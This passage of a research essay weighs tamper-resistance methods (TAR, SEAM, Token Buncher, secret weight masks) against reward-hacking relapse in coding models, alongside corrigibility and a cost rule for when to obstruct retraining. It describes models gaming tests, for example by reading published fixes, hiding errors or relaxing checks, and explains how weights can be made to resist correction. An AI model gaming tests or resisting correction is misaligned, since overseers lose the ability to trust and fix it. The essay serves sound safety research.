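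For a developer worried about reward hacking, the threat is accidental relapse, in which a few flawed tests slip into an otherwise sound training set. This looks more like the weak attack than the full-strength one. If that comparison is fair, a tuned defense might give useful protection with a moderate loss of ability. But the weak attack was short, and its fixed 2% of harmful examples does not reproduce how reinforcement learning can make a rare hack common by rewarding it repeatedly. The researchers also did not test whether the tuned models could be corrected afterward.

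### Adapting TAR to reward hacking

To use TAR against reward hacking, a developer would replace the hazardous text in the inner loop with training that teaches the hack. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues corrected relapsed in 22 steps, so 64 simulated steps would cover a relapse that fast. Each step would take more compute, because in reinforcement learning the copy has to write programs and run them against tests in every round.

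The refusal version of TAR is the best guide to how well this might work, and its results were modest. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary refusal-trained model. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues say they were not trying to lower the rate before an attack, but that rate would matter a great deal to a developer who had just corrected a model. If the protected model hacked twice as often from the start, much of the correction would be lost.

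The retain loss could also help preserve a hack that remains unnoticed in the corrected model. It keeps the model's activations on ordinary data close to their starting values, and a coding model's ordinary data would include coding problems, possibly some that the model still hacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had a similar problem with hazardous knowledge. After their first release, they discovered that their supposedly harmless data contained a good deal of hazardous text, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. They cleaned the data and retrained the models.

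TAR's structure does allow a possible remedy. Ordinary meta-learning, the technique it builds on, looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, and TAR reverses that aim for harmful tasks. A developer could pursue both aims at once by adding a second inner loop that trains a copy on honest solutions and an extra term that is low when the correction succeeds:

λ_corr · E[L_honest(correct(θ))]

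No published experiment appears to have tested this. In the linear case from the previous section, the two aims conflict whenever hacks and corrections share the same prompts. The conflict might be weaker in a full network. But the developer could rehearse corrections only for known hacks, and would have to hope that the result carried over to undiscovered ones.

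## Models built to lose capability under harmful training (SEAM)

Models protected by TAR often had poor general knowledge after an attack, a side effect that Tamirisa and colleagues accepted. SEAM makes this damage the main defense. Harmful training still changes a SEAM model, but it also ruins the model's general ability. A developer who has to correct such a model again therefore needs to know whether the correction would damage it, as well as how long it would take.

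### From blocking a task to damaging the model

The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). The goal was to publish models that are useful for most purposes but no better than an untrained model as a starting point for harmful ones. The method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, fine-tunes copies of the model on the harmful task and adjusts the original so that the copies do worse. TAR later adapted this method to large language models.

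Henderson and colleagues tested the protection on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a set of professional biographies. The model had to keep its ability to identify each person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. An attacker who tried 50 combinations of training settings did about as well with the protected model as with one whose weights were random. The protection procedure had simulated only 16 steps of training, while the attacks ran for up to 1,000. The researchers checked harmless training only on the profession task, which the protection procedure had trained, and left other harmless tasks to future work.

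Earlier "self-destructing" models were only hard to train for one task. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) argues that such defenses fail under higher learning rates and more data because the harmful gradient still leads toward harmful behavior. Its method, SEAM, lets harmful training proceed but makes it reduce the model's general ability. *CTRAP* (2025), which has a similar aim, simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the model to repeat a fixed, meaningless token after that step.

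### SEAM's loss

SEAM compares two gradients at the model's current weights. One, g_a, comes from harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and the other, g_b, comes from ordinary instructions. Cosine similarity measures how far the two point the same way:

L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. SEAM trains the model to lower this number, so that a training step that reduces the harmful loss increases the ordinary one. The full objective is

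L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to elicit them, and each extra step further damages the model. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps L_ul from ruining the model. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

Lowering the cosine requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights move, which depends on the Hessian. For a model with 7 billion weights, that matrix has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM needs only the product of the Hessian and a direction v, which it estimates by computing the gradient g at two nearby points:

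Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

The estimate becomes inaccurate if ε is too large and numerically unstable if it is too small. Wang and colleagues used 0.001.

### One harmful step with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, the ordinary gradient is (1, 0) and the harmful gradient is (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. A harmful training step with a learning rate of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of the harmful gradient, so the weights move by (0.08, −0.06).

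For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement. The harmful loss therefore changes by −0.8 × 0.08 + 0.6 × (−0.06) = −0.10, and the ordinary loss by 1 × 0.08 = +0.08. The model gets better at the harmful task but loses general ability. If the gradients kept these directions for ten steps, the ordinary loss would rise by about 0.8. If the cosine between the gradients were 0, the harmful step would leave the ordinary loss unchanged to first order.

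The value −0.8 is only an illustration. Wang and colleagues plotted gradients from SEAM models and found that the angle between the two gradients was more than 90 degrees in every layer they examined.

### When a correction would do the same damage

The trap depends on the direction of a training step, regardless of the training's purpose. The following argument is an inference from SEAM's loss. Suppose the example also has a corrective gradient of length 1, whose overlap is its cosine with the harmful gradient. The table shows the change in the ordinary loss after one corrective step at a learning rate of 0.1. In the best case, the part of the correction that does not overlap improves ordinary skill as much as it can. In the neutral case, which requires a third weight, that part has no effect on ordinary skill.

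| Overlap with the harmful gradient | Ordinary loss, best case | Ordinary loss, neutral case |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| 0 | −0.060 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.033 | +0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.048 |
| 0.8 | +0.028 | +0.064 |
| 1 | +0.080 | +0.080 |

The correction damages the model whenever the overlap is above 0.6, regardless of what the rest of the correction does. At lower overlaps, the result depends on the rest of the correction, and if the rest is neutral, any positive overlap does some harm.

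Whether corrections for reward hacking would overlap in this way depends on which hack the developer is correcting. In the linear case described earlier, the gradient that undoes a relapse is opposite to the one that caused it. The overlap is −1, so the correction would restore general ability. Methods based on curvature lack this advantage because they slow both directions equally.

A hack that the developer missed is a harder case, because the correction starts from the protected weights and trains on new honest solutions. An honest solution and a hack for the same task often restate the problem in the same words and define the same function. If the model does not already predict those words well, training on either pushes it toward them, so the gradients overlap. L_ul could increase the overlap, since it raises the loss on the whole hacking answer, including the parts it shares with an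 honest solution.

Correcting the reward and using reinforcement learning might overlap less. Many reinforcement learning methods score each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, so a good answer makes the shared opening words more likely and a bad one makes them less likely by about as much. The remaining update comes mostly from the places where hacks and honest solutions differ.

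A developer could also include honest solutions to the coding tasks in SEAM's ordinary data. Training would then push the honest and hacking gradients apart, although the text shared by the two kinds of solutions would limit how far. Before starting a correction, the developer could compute the correction's gradient on the protected model and compare it with the ordinary gradient. A negative cosine between them would suggest that the first steps will reduce general ability.

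### SEAM's own tests

Wang and colleagues built SEAM versions of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and 4,000 ordinary instructions. Most of their tests used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The standard attack was 250 steps of training on 1,000 new harmful examples. The table shows a classifier's harmfulness rating and the average score on four benchmarks of general ability, both out of 100. Results after the attack are averages over 20 runs.

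| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, unprotected | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

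At the two highest learning rates, the SEAM model performed close to chance and answered questions with strings of stray words. At the lower rates, it mostly kept refusing but lost between 3 and 12 points of general ability.

Lowering the learning rate did not prevent the damage. At 10⁻⁶, the SEAM model's general ability score fell from 45.5 after 2,500 steps to 39.2 after 12,500 and 25.7 after 50,000. SpecDef's protection, by contrast, failed at a low enough learning rate in the image-generation test. Long runs at low learning rates are common in reinforcement learning, so this result would matter for a coding model if the trap also worked there.

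Protection was weaker on the Llama 3 models. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general ability stays above 30. None of the attacks in their main comparison on Llama 2 compromised the model, but two attacks on other models did. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 12.6 for harmfulness and 35.5 for general ability after an attack at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 17.5 and 40.4 after an attack at 10⁻⁴. SEAM also lowered Llama 3.1's general ability by about six points before any attack.

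The trap also worked on kinds of harm not used to build it. When the model was trained to resist harmful data from seven categories and attacked with data from the other seven, its general ability still fell to 26.6 at the highest learning rate. But at the lowest learning rate, its general ability stayed at 49.7 and harmfulness reached 11.7, so by the same standard this attack did compromise Llama 2. The trap's breadth helps against a stronger attack, but it also means a developer cannot assume that the trap responds only to the examples used to build it.

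Another test, closer to an accidental relapse, mixed 20% harmful examples into ordinary instructions. Harmfulness rose to 76.6 in the unprotected model and 9.5 in the SEAM model. The SEAM model's general ability stayed at 50.8, so SEAM prevented most of the harm here without triggering the collapse.

### Harmless fine-tuning

SEAM's tests of harmless training also run the same training on an unprotected model, which the TAR economics test does not. All of these figures are accuracies or scores out of 100 after fine-tuning.

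| Fine-tuning task | Unprotected | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Topics of news articles (AGNEWS) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| Math and logic questions (MMLU) | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| Medical questions (MMLU) | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Law and politics questions (MMLU) | 52.8 | 53.5 |

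The differences are small and in both directions. However, sorting film reviews and answering exam questions have little in common with answering dangerous requests, so these tasks should rarely produce a gradient that overlaps the harmful one.

In an experiment much closer to the protected behavior, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with suitable answers. On a separate test, the SEAM model's wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8%, while it still refused 98% of unsafe requests. Its general ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4. In effect, the fine-tuning successfully made a small correction to a fault close to the protected behavior.

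This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the researchers used LoRA, which did little damage to SEAM models even when the training data was harmful. In four such attacks, general ability stayed between 43.6 and 48.6. Full fine-tuning on harmful data did much more damage, so this result cannot show that full fine-tuning on corrective data would be safe.

### Token Buncher: obstructing reinforcement learning

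SEAM simulates supervised training, whereas a reward-hacking model usually relapses through reinforcement learning. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense against harmful reinforcement learning. The attacker has no harmful answers to imitate, only harmful requests and a model that scores the replies. About 100 steps of this training undid the safety training of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and barely affected their math scores. Similarly, a coding model trained with reinforcement learning on leaky tests stays capable while it learns to cheat.

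Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. Suppose training samples four answers to each prompt and compares their scores. If the model answers harmfully 20% of the time, 59% of these groups will contain at least one harmful answer to reward, but if it answers harmfully 0.1% of the time, only 0.4% of them will. When all four answers are the same, they get the same score, so comparing them doesn't change the model.

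Token Buncher therefore lowers the model's entropy on harmful requests, so that it gives almost the same refusal each time. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on the training gradient:

‖∇J‖ ≤ C√H

Here J is the quantity the attacker's training maximizes, H is the average entropy of the model's answers, and C is a constant that depends on the largest possible reward. Reducing the entropy to a hundredth of its value lowers the limit on the gradient to a tenth, whatever the reward favors. The proof assumes the model is still close to its starting point. A small gradient also does not guarantee small steps, because AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales gradients. The evidence that training stalls in practice comes from the tests.

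The method has two parts, and training alternates between them after a warm-up:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards low entropy on 10,000 harmful requests. On 800 ordinary ones, it rewards staying close to the original model.
2. A component called Token Noiser spreads 1% of the probability at random over all the words the model would otherwise avoid. If an attacker forces probability away from the refusal, it goes to random words and the answers become gibberish.

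The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after harmful reinforcement learning with GRPO, a common algorithm. The harmfulness columns give the share of 400 harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

| Protection | Harmful answers before the attack | Harmful answers after the attack | GSM8K accuracy before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75% | 45.00% | 89.4% |
| RepNoise | 6.00% | 48.50% | 77.0% |
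| Booster | 0.50% | 38.25% | 69.0% |
| CTRAP | 1.00% | 34.50% | 60.2% |
| SEAM | 9.75% | 42.50% | 36.4% |
| Token Buncher | 0.00% | 0.75% | 87.6% |

Across three models, four reinforcement learning algorithms and two sets of harmful requests, no model with Token Buncher gave more than 2% harmful answers. The older defenses, SEAM among them, were built for supervised attacks, and SEAM's model became nearly as harmful as the unprotected one. On a test of hazardous knowledge phrased as malicious requests, its accuracy rose from 14% to 53%, so the training apparently did not trigger the intended collapse. This matters for reward hacking because SEAM alone might do little to stop a relapse caused by a flawed reward, and might interfere just as little with a correction made through a sound one. SEAM's GSM8K score was also low, a far worse loss than Wang and colleagues or Kuo and colleagues measured,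 possibly because Feng and colleagues used default settings.

Token Buncher's damage comes from its Token Noiser component. After the attack, the protected Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8% on GSM8K, down from 87.6%. Without Token Noiser, it scored 89.0% and still gave only 1.25% harmful answers, so a developer guarding against accidents might leave it out. Without it, however, an attacker who also rewarded high entropy raised harmful answers to 44.75%. Some ordinary reinforcement learning recipes include an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, so a developer could weaken the protection the same way by accident.

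Feng and colleagues tested harmless training on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. During reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the accuracy of the protected and unprotected models rose steadily, with no large gap between them. Supervised training on an arithmetic puzzle had the same result. The protection also survived, since harmful reinforcement learning after either kind of training produced at most 0.64% harmful answers. Training on a mixture of 90% math problems and 10% harmful requests raised harmful answers to only 0.25%.

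These results show that the method can leave reinforcement learning on other prompts unobstructed. They don't show that it would do the same for corrections, because Token Buncher's obstruction depends on the prompt. It lowers entropy on harmful requests and preserves the original behavior on ordinary ones. Hacks and honest programs answer the same coding prompts, so to obstruct hacking a developer would have to lower entropy on those prompts. The gradient bound holds for any reward, including a corrected one. If a missed hack remained and the model wrote the same cheating program every time, there would be no honest program for complete tests to reward.

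Supervised correction might still work, since it supplies the honest program rather than relying on the model to write one. Token Buncher does not claim to stop supervised training on its own. But when Feng and colleagues applied harmful supervised training and then harmful reinforcement learning, the protected model lost general ability as it became more harmful. They did not test whether honest examples on the protected prompts would cause a similar loss.

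### A damaged model compared with a slow one

When training is only slow, the developer can see that the hacking rate has hardly changed and can run more steps or raise the learning rate, though this takes more time and compute. The model is no worse at the end than at the start. SpecDef's divergence is more abrupt, but it usually appears within about ten steps and makes it clear that the run has failed.

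If the correction overlaps the harmful direction, adding steps or raising the learning rate does more damage to a SEAM model. The hacking rate might still fall as hoped, so a developer who watched only that number could mistake the run for a success. This is particularly likely at a low learning rate, where the 2,500-step attack reduced general ability by about five points.

Further training does not repair the model after an attack. Wang and colleagues took a Llama 2 model whose general ability score an attack had reduced to 24.5 and trained it on 10,000 ordinary instructions for 50 epochs. Its score rose to 25.5, compared with 51.6 for the original model. When they mixed in harmful examples, the score reached 25.8.

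A developer with a saved copy from before the correction can discard the damaged model and lose only the training run. That makes a complete collapse less dangerous than a loss of a few points, which may go unnoticed until the developer has released the model or trained it further. Testing general capability every few hundred steps would catch most such losses, but the saved copy still has the missed hack and can lose capability in the same way if corrected again.

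## Whether and when to obstruct further training

Each method described so far could slow or block a second correction, or let it damage the model. A developer must therefore decide whether protecting the first correction is worth that risk, and when to apply the protection. Researchers give conflicting advice, partly because they make different assumptions about who will train the model next.

### Two views of a model that resists change

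In *Foundational Models Must Be Designed To Yield Safer Loss Landscapes*, Uppal and Tankala (2025) argue that developers should build resistance to harmful fine-tuning into a model during pretraining rather than rely on measures added afterward, because a little adversarial data can easily undo the safety training of leading models. Their position paper proposes shaping the loss landscape, making models self-destruct under harmful training, and constraining the optimization, while keeping beneficial fine-tuning possible.

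Rosati and colleagues had a similar aim in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They pointed out that the techniques used to align a model could also make it more toxic or power-seeking.

The opposing view comes from work on corrigibility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the definition from Soares and colleagues (2015), in which a corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an agent learns a goal better if it does not resist training, but many partly learned goals give it a reason to avoid further updates.

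Corrigibility in this sense concerns a system's behavior, whereas obstruction acts on its weights. An obstructed model might follow every instruction during a corrective run and still learn nothing from it. To fix mistakes, a developer needs both weights that respond to the correction and a model that doesn't work against it.

### The timing argument

Obstructing further training preserves whatever behavior the model has at the time. This is useful if the behavior is right, since most later changes would make it worse, but it also makes any faults harder to correct. Keeping a model correctable is therefore most valuable while the developer is unsure of its behavior, and less so as the evidence improves. On this argument, resisting change is desirable only once the developer knows the behavior is right.

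Anthropic makes a related argument in its document on the character it wants Claude models to have. Current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without being aware of it, so people must be able to notice and correct the errors. Anthropic ties this to the present period and expects the restrictions to loosen as alignment and interpretability research matures. It also doesn't require Claude to support retraining by someone who has stolen its weights. An obstruction in the weights, however, affects a training step in the same way whoever runs it.

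The timing argument does not rule out all early resistance. A developer can decide before pretraining that a model should never learn to make biological weapons, and no later test of the model is likely to change that decision. But a correction for reward hacking doesn't exist until the model has learned to hack and the developer has trained it to stop, and resistance built in during pretraining would come before both. That resistance would have to let the model learn to program by reinforcement learning and then accept the correction, while preventing it from relearning the hack on the same kinds of prompts. Uppal and Tankala's proposal would need this selectivity, which is the hardest kind to achieve for reward hacking.

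Even after a first correction, the developer rarely knows that the behavior is right, because repairs are often incomplete and some hacks may go undetected. A practical approach is to weigh the remaining doubt about the model against the risk of relapse, both of which depend on who will train it. A strict reading of the argument would rule out obstruction altogether, since no test proves that a model has no hacks left. That standard is too demanding, because developers act on incomplete evidence in other decisions and waiting is risky if the correction is likely to wear off in the meantime.

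### Three situations

The remedy suggested for SpecDef is to correct an unobstructed copy of the model and obstruct a duplicate for release. This also works with other methods, although repeating the obstruction takes much more compute with TAR. How much the remedy helps depends on who has which copy.

| Situation | Who would retrain the model | Who bears the loss | What happens to the unobstructed copy |
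|---|---|---|---|
| Private weights | The developer | The developer, through slower corrections and updates | The developer trains it, so a relapse would happen there |
| Fine-tuning as a service | Customers, on the company's computers | Customers, whose fine-tuning works less well, and the company, which sells less of it | The company corrects it and replaces the model on offer |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Users who want to adapt or correct it | The publisher corrects it, but earlier downloads do not change |

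If the weights are private, only the developer's own training could bring the hack back. Rosati and colleagues consider curvature control unnecessary when the defender controls that training. The developer can count hacks during the run, stop it and return to an earlier copy. Obstructing the copy in training would slow every correction. The developer might still obstruct the deployed copy in case the weights are stolen, but a thief is unlikely to want a coding model that cheats on its tests.

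When fine-tuning is sold as a service, customers supply the data, and one who trains a coding model against a leaky test suite could accidentally bring back reward hacking that had been corrected. Long runs may be especially risky. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al., 2026) derives a law in which the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so if the law holds, a run twice as long does sixteen times the damage. The law describes safety guardrails, and corrections for reward hacking may wear off differently.

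The company can correct its unobstructed copy, but models that customers have already fine-tuned came from the old version and may still have its hacks. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, which is feasible if the company or the customer kept the data. Because the company runs the fine-tuning itself, it can also test each customer's model for hacking before delivering it, which doesn't make the model harder to train.

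Suppose a publisher releases an obstructed open-weight coding model and three months later discovers that it still games one kind of test. The publisher corrects its own copy and releases a new obstructed version. A company that built a product on the old version can switch, but it has to redo its own adaptations. If it keeps the old version, the obstruction also makes it harder for the company to train the hack away.

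O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's point that once people can download a model's weights, nobody can roll back all existing copies. The same passage lists outside researchers' ability to address a model's flaws as a benefit of open release. Obstruction removes much of that benefit for flaws that only training can fix.

Obstructing further training may also do little against determined attackers. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper warns that current defenses fail after dozens of adversarial fine-tuning steps and that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from 7,000 models. The obstruction barely hinders an attacker who has a workaround, but it has its full effect on an ordinary user who tries a standard correction.

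### Giving some users a key

A publisher could let trusted users train the model and obstruct everyone else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, do this with a secret list of weights called a mask. Early in pretraining, they select the 70% of the weights with the largest gradients, then train only those and leave the others at their starting values. They publish all the weights but not the mask. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both groups, and the loss rises steeply when the untrained weights move. Someone with the mask can avoid this by keeping those weights fixed.

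The tests used a model of about 1.1 billion parameters and nine language tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the protected model scored 59.6 on average, compared with 68.6 for a model pretrained in the usual way. The protected model still learned a good deal without the mask. On one question-answering task it rose from 51% to 64%, while the ordinary model reached 79%. Fine-tuning with the mask matched or beat fine-tuning without it but recovered only part of the loss, so even trusted users would get somewhat worse results.

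Wang, Li and colleagues report that the method preserves the model's original ability. This is weak evidence, because both models scored close to chance on several of the tasks before fine-tuning. Such a test might miss the harm that a protection would do to a capable model.

A mask controls who can train the model, whatever data they use. This avoids the problem that hacks and corrections share the same prompts, since a user with the mask can train on either. But a user who finds a hack has to ask the publisher for the mask to correct it, and the protection ends if the mask leaks. The mask would also not protect the developer's own training from leaky tests, because that training would use the mask.

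*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) uses a key for another purpose, to switch on a private ability by rearranging a small share of a model's weights. Fine-tuning the public version on related data did not recover the ability, and neither did knowing up to 90% of the key. This could suit a publisher that wants to reserve an ability for some users, but a developer who has corrected reward hacking doesn't want any user to be able to switch it back on.

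### A rule for deciding

The considerations so far fit a simple rule. Obstruct the model when

p × H > K + n × c

Here p is the chance that the hack returns if the developer does not obstruct, and H is the harm it would do. K is the loss from reduced capability, n is the number of later updates and c is the extra cost of each one. An update can be a correction, a capability update or a customer's fine-tuning run. The rule assumes that the obstruction prevents every relapse. If it prevents only half, p should be halved.

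The numbers in the following examples are invented. A developer with private weights plans 12 updates, each with a 2% chance of bringing the hack back. The chance that it returns at least once is 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%. If its return would cost $5 million, the expected harm is about $1.1 million. Obstruction costs $0.2 million in lost ability and $0.3 million for each update, a total of $3.8 million, so the developer should not obstruct further training.

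| Invented case, in millions of dollars | p × H | K | n × c | K + n × c | Obstruct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private weights, 12 updates | 21.5% × 5 = 1.1 | 0.2 | 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 | 3.8 | No |
| Private weights, 2 updates | 4% × 5 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Fine-tuning service, customers' training slightly worse | 30% × 4 = 1.2 | 0.2 | 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service, customers' training blocked | 30% × 4 = 1.2 | 0.2 | 500 × 0.01 = 5.0 | 5.2 | No |
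| Open weights | 50% × 4 = 2.0 | 0.4 | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 | 1.4 | Yes |

Planning fewer updates does not strengthen a private developer's case for obstruction. It lowers the cost, but it also lowers the chance of relapse, because the hack can return only during an update. Obstruction adds $0.3 million to the cost of each update, compared with $0.1 million of expected harm from relapse, so the decision is the same however many updates are planned. The situation is different for fine-tuning services and open-weight publishers because relapse can happen in training that other people run.

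The two rows for the fine-tuning service differ only in how much the obstruction interferes with customers' work. A method that blocks all training, as SpecDef does, would do far more harm than the relapses it prevented would have.

The open-weight case changes once the publisher allows for a missed hack. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one remains, and that it would cost $4 million among users who keep the old version and can't correct it. This adds $1.2 million, raising the total cost to $2.6 million, and obstruction is no longer worthwhile. If the publisher spends several more months searching for hacks and lowers the chance to 5%, the addition falls to $0.2 million and the total to $1.6 million, which makes obstruction worthwhile again. The timing argument works the same way, since only the publisher's confidence in the model has changed.

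A publisher that counts only its own losses can also obstruct too readily. In the open-weight case, users bear the whole $1 million cost of worse fine-tuning and the $1.2 million cost of a missed hack, so the publisher would count only $0.4 million.

Real values are hard to obtain, probably most of all for p, the chance of relapse. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the corrected model relapsed soon after the leaky tests returned. If other corrections are this fragile, p is close to the chance that later training contains a loophole the model can exploit, and a developer can reduce that chance without limiting the model's ability to learn.

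### Making relapse less likely

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a developer did this for two models, Pro (about 1 trillion parameters) and Flash (about 310 billion). In repository-repair tasks, which involve fixing a bug in an existing software project, the recurring hack was to find the published fix instead of working one out. For example, a model asked to repair an old copy of the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read its source code.

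Xiaomi combined several measures:

- Before reinforcement learning, it trained the models on examples built from earlier hacks. In each one, the model recognizes the faulty reasoning, revises it and continues with the task as specified.
- It removed build logs, leftover patches, later project history and other files that could reveal a solution, and cut off network access to published fixes.
- It ran a "hack agent", a model instructed to find exploits, on the cleaned tasks. The agent uncovered many routes that Xiaomi had not seen in training. Xiaomi closed them and ran the agent again, repeating this until it found no successful exploit in any task.
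- During training, it audited the models' attempts and used the findings to fix the tasks further. When a grading model confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, the attempt earned no reward.

Xiaomi reports that the share of attempts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2% throughout its own models' final runs. This figure covers only the hacks that the graders caught. All the measures were in place during those runs, so the figure doesn't show how much each one contributed. Xiaomi also warns that a model may discover shortcuts during training that the earlier search missed.

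A separate comparison suggests that the grading helped with milder gaming. Without it, Flash increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and changed settings just for the evaluation to pass the tests. With it, the model tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. The grader also compared solutions for quality, so the improvement may not have come from penalizing hacks.

Xiaomi's spending allows a rough comparison with the cost of obstruction. Reinforcement learning for its Pro model cost $2.6 million. Grading took 12.7% of that, or about $330,000, not counting the cost of cleaning the tasks and running the hack agent. An obstruction that doubled the number of training steps would add about $2.6 million if each step cost the same. An obstruction that blocked the run would have prevented Pro's improvement from 58.4 to 72.6 on a test of long programming tasks.

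Obstruction would also need new tests before anyone could rely on it in a run like this. Xiaomi used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a variant of Muon, the optimizer that tolerated the largest multipliers in the SpecDef experiments. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a delay measured in steps on a small model gives little idea of how long the protection would last.

Hardening the tasks reduces p in the rule. In the invented private case, suppose it lowers the chance of relapse from 2% to 0.5% per update. It then prevents $75,000 of expected harm each time and is worth doing if it costs less than that. An obstruction could then prevent at most $25,000 of expected harm per update, at an extra cost of $300,000. The hardened tasks would also help the developer correct the model, since corrective reinforcement learning needs a reward that the model can't easily game.

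Hardening the training tasks has a different weakness, which is that the model may still know how to hack, so one overlooked loophole in a later task can bring the behavior back. Hardening also protects only the training that uses the hardened tasks, and someone who downloads a published model will train it on others, perhaps with tests that can be gamed. Xiaomi released a set of its training environments, and a publisher that released hardened ones would let users continue training more safely without preventing them from correcting the model. Users who trained on their own tests would still risk a relapse, so an open-weight publisher has the strongest reason to consider obstruction, even though its users have the most to lose if a hack remains.
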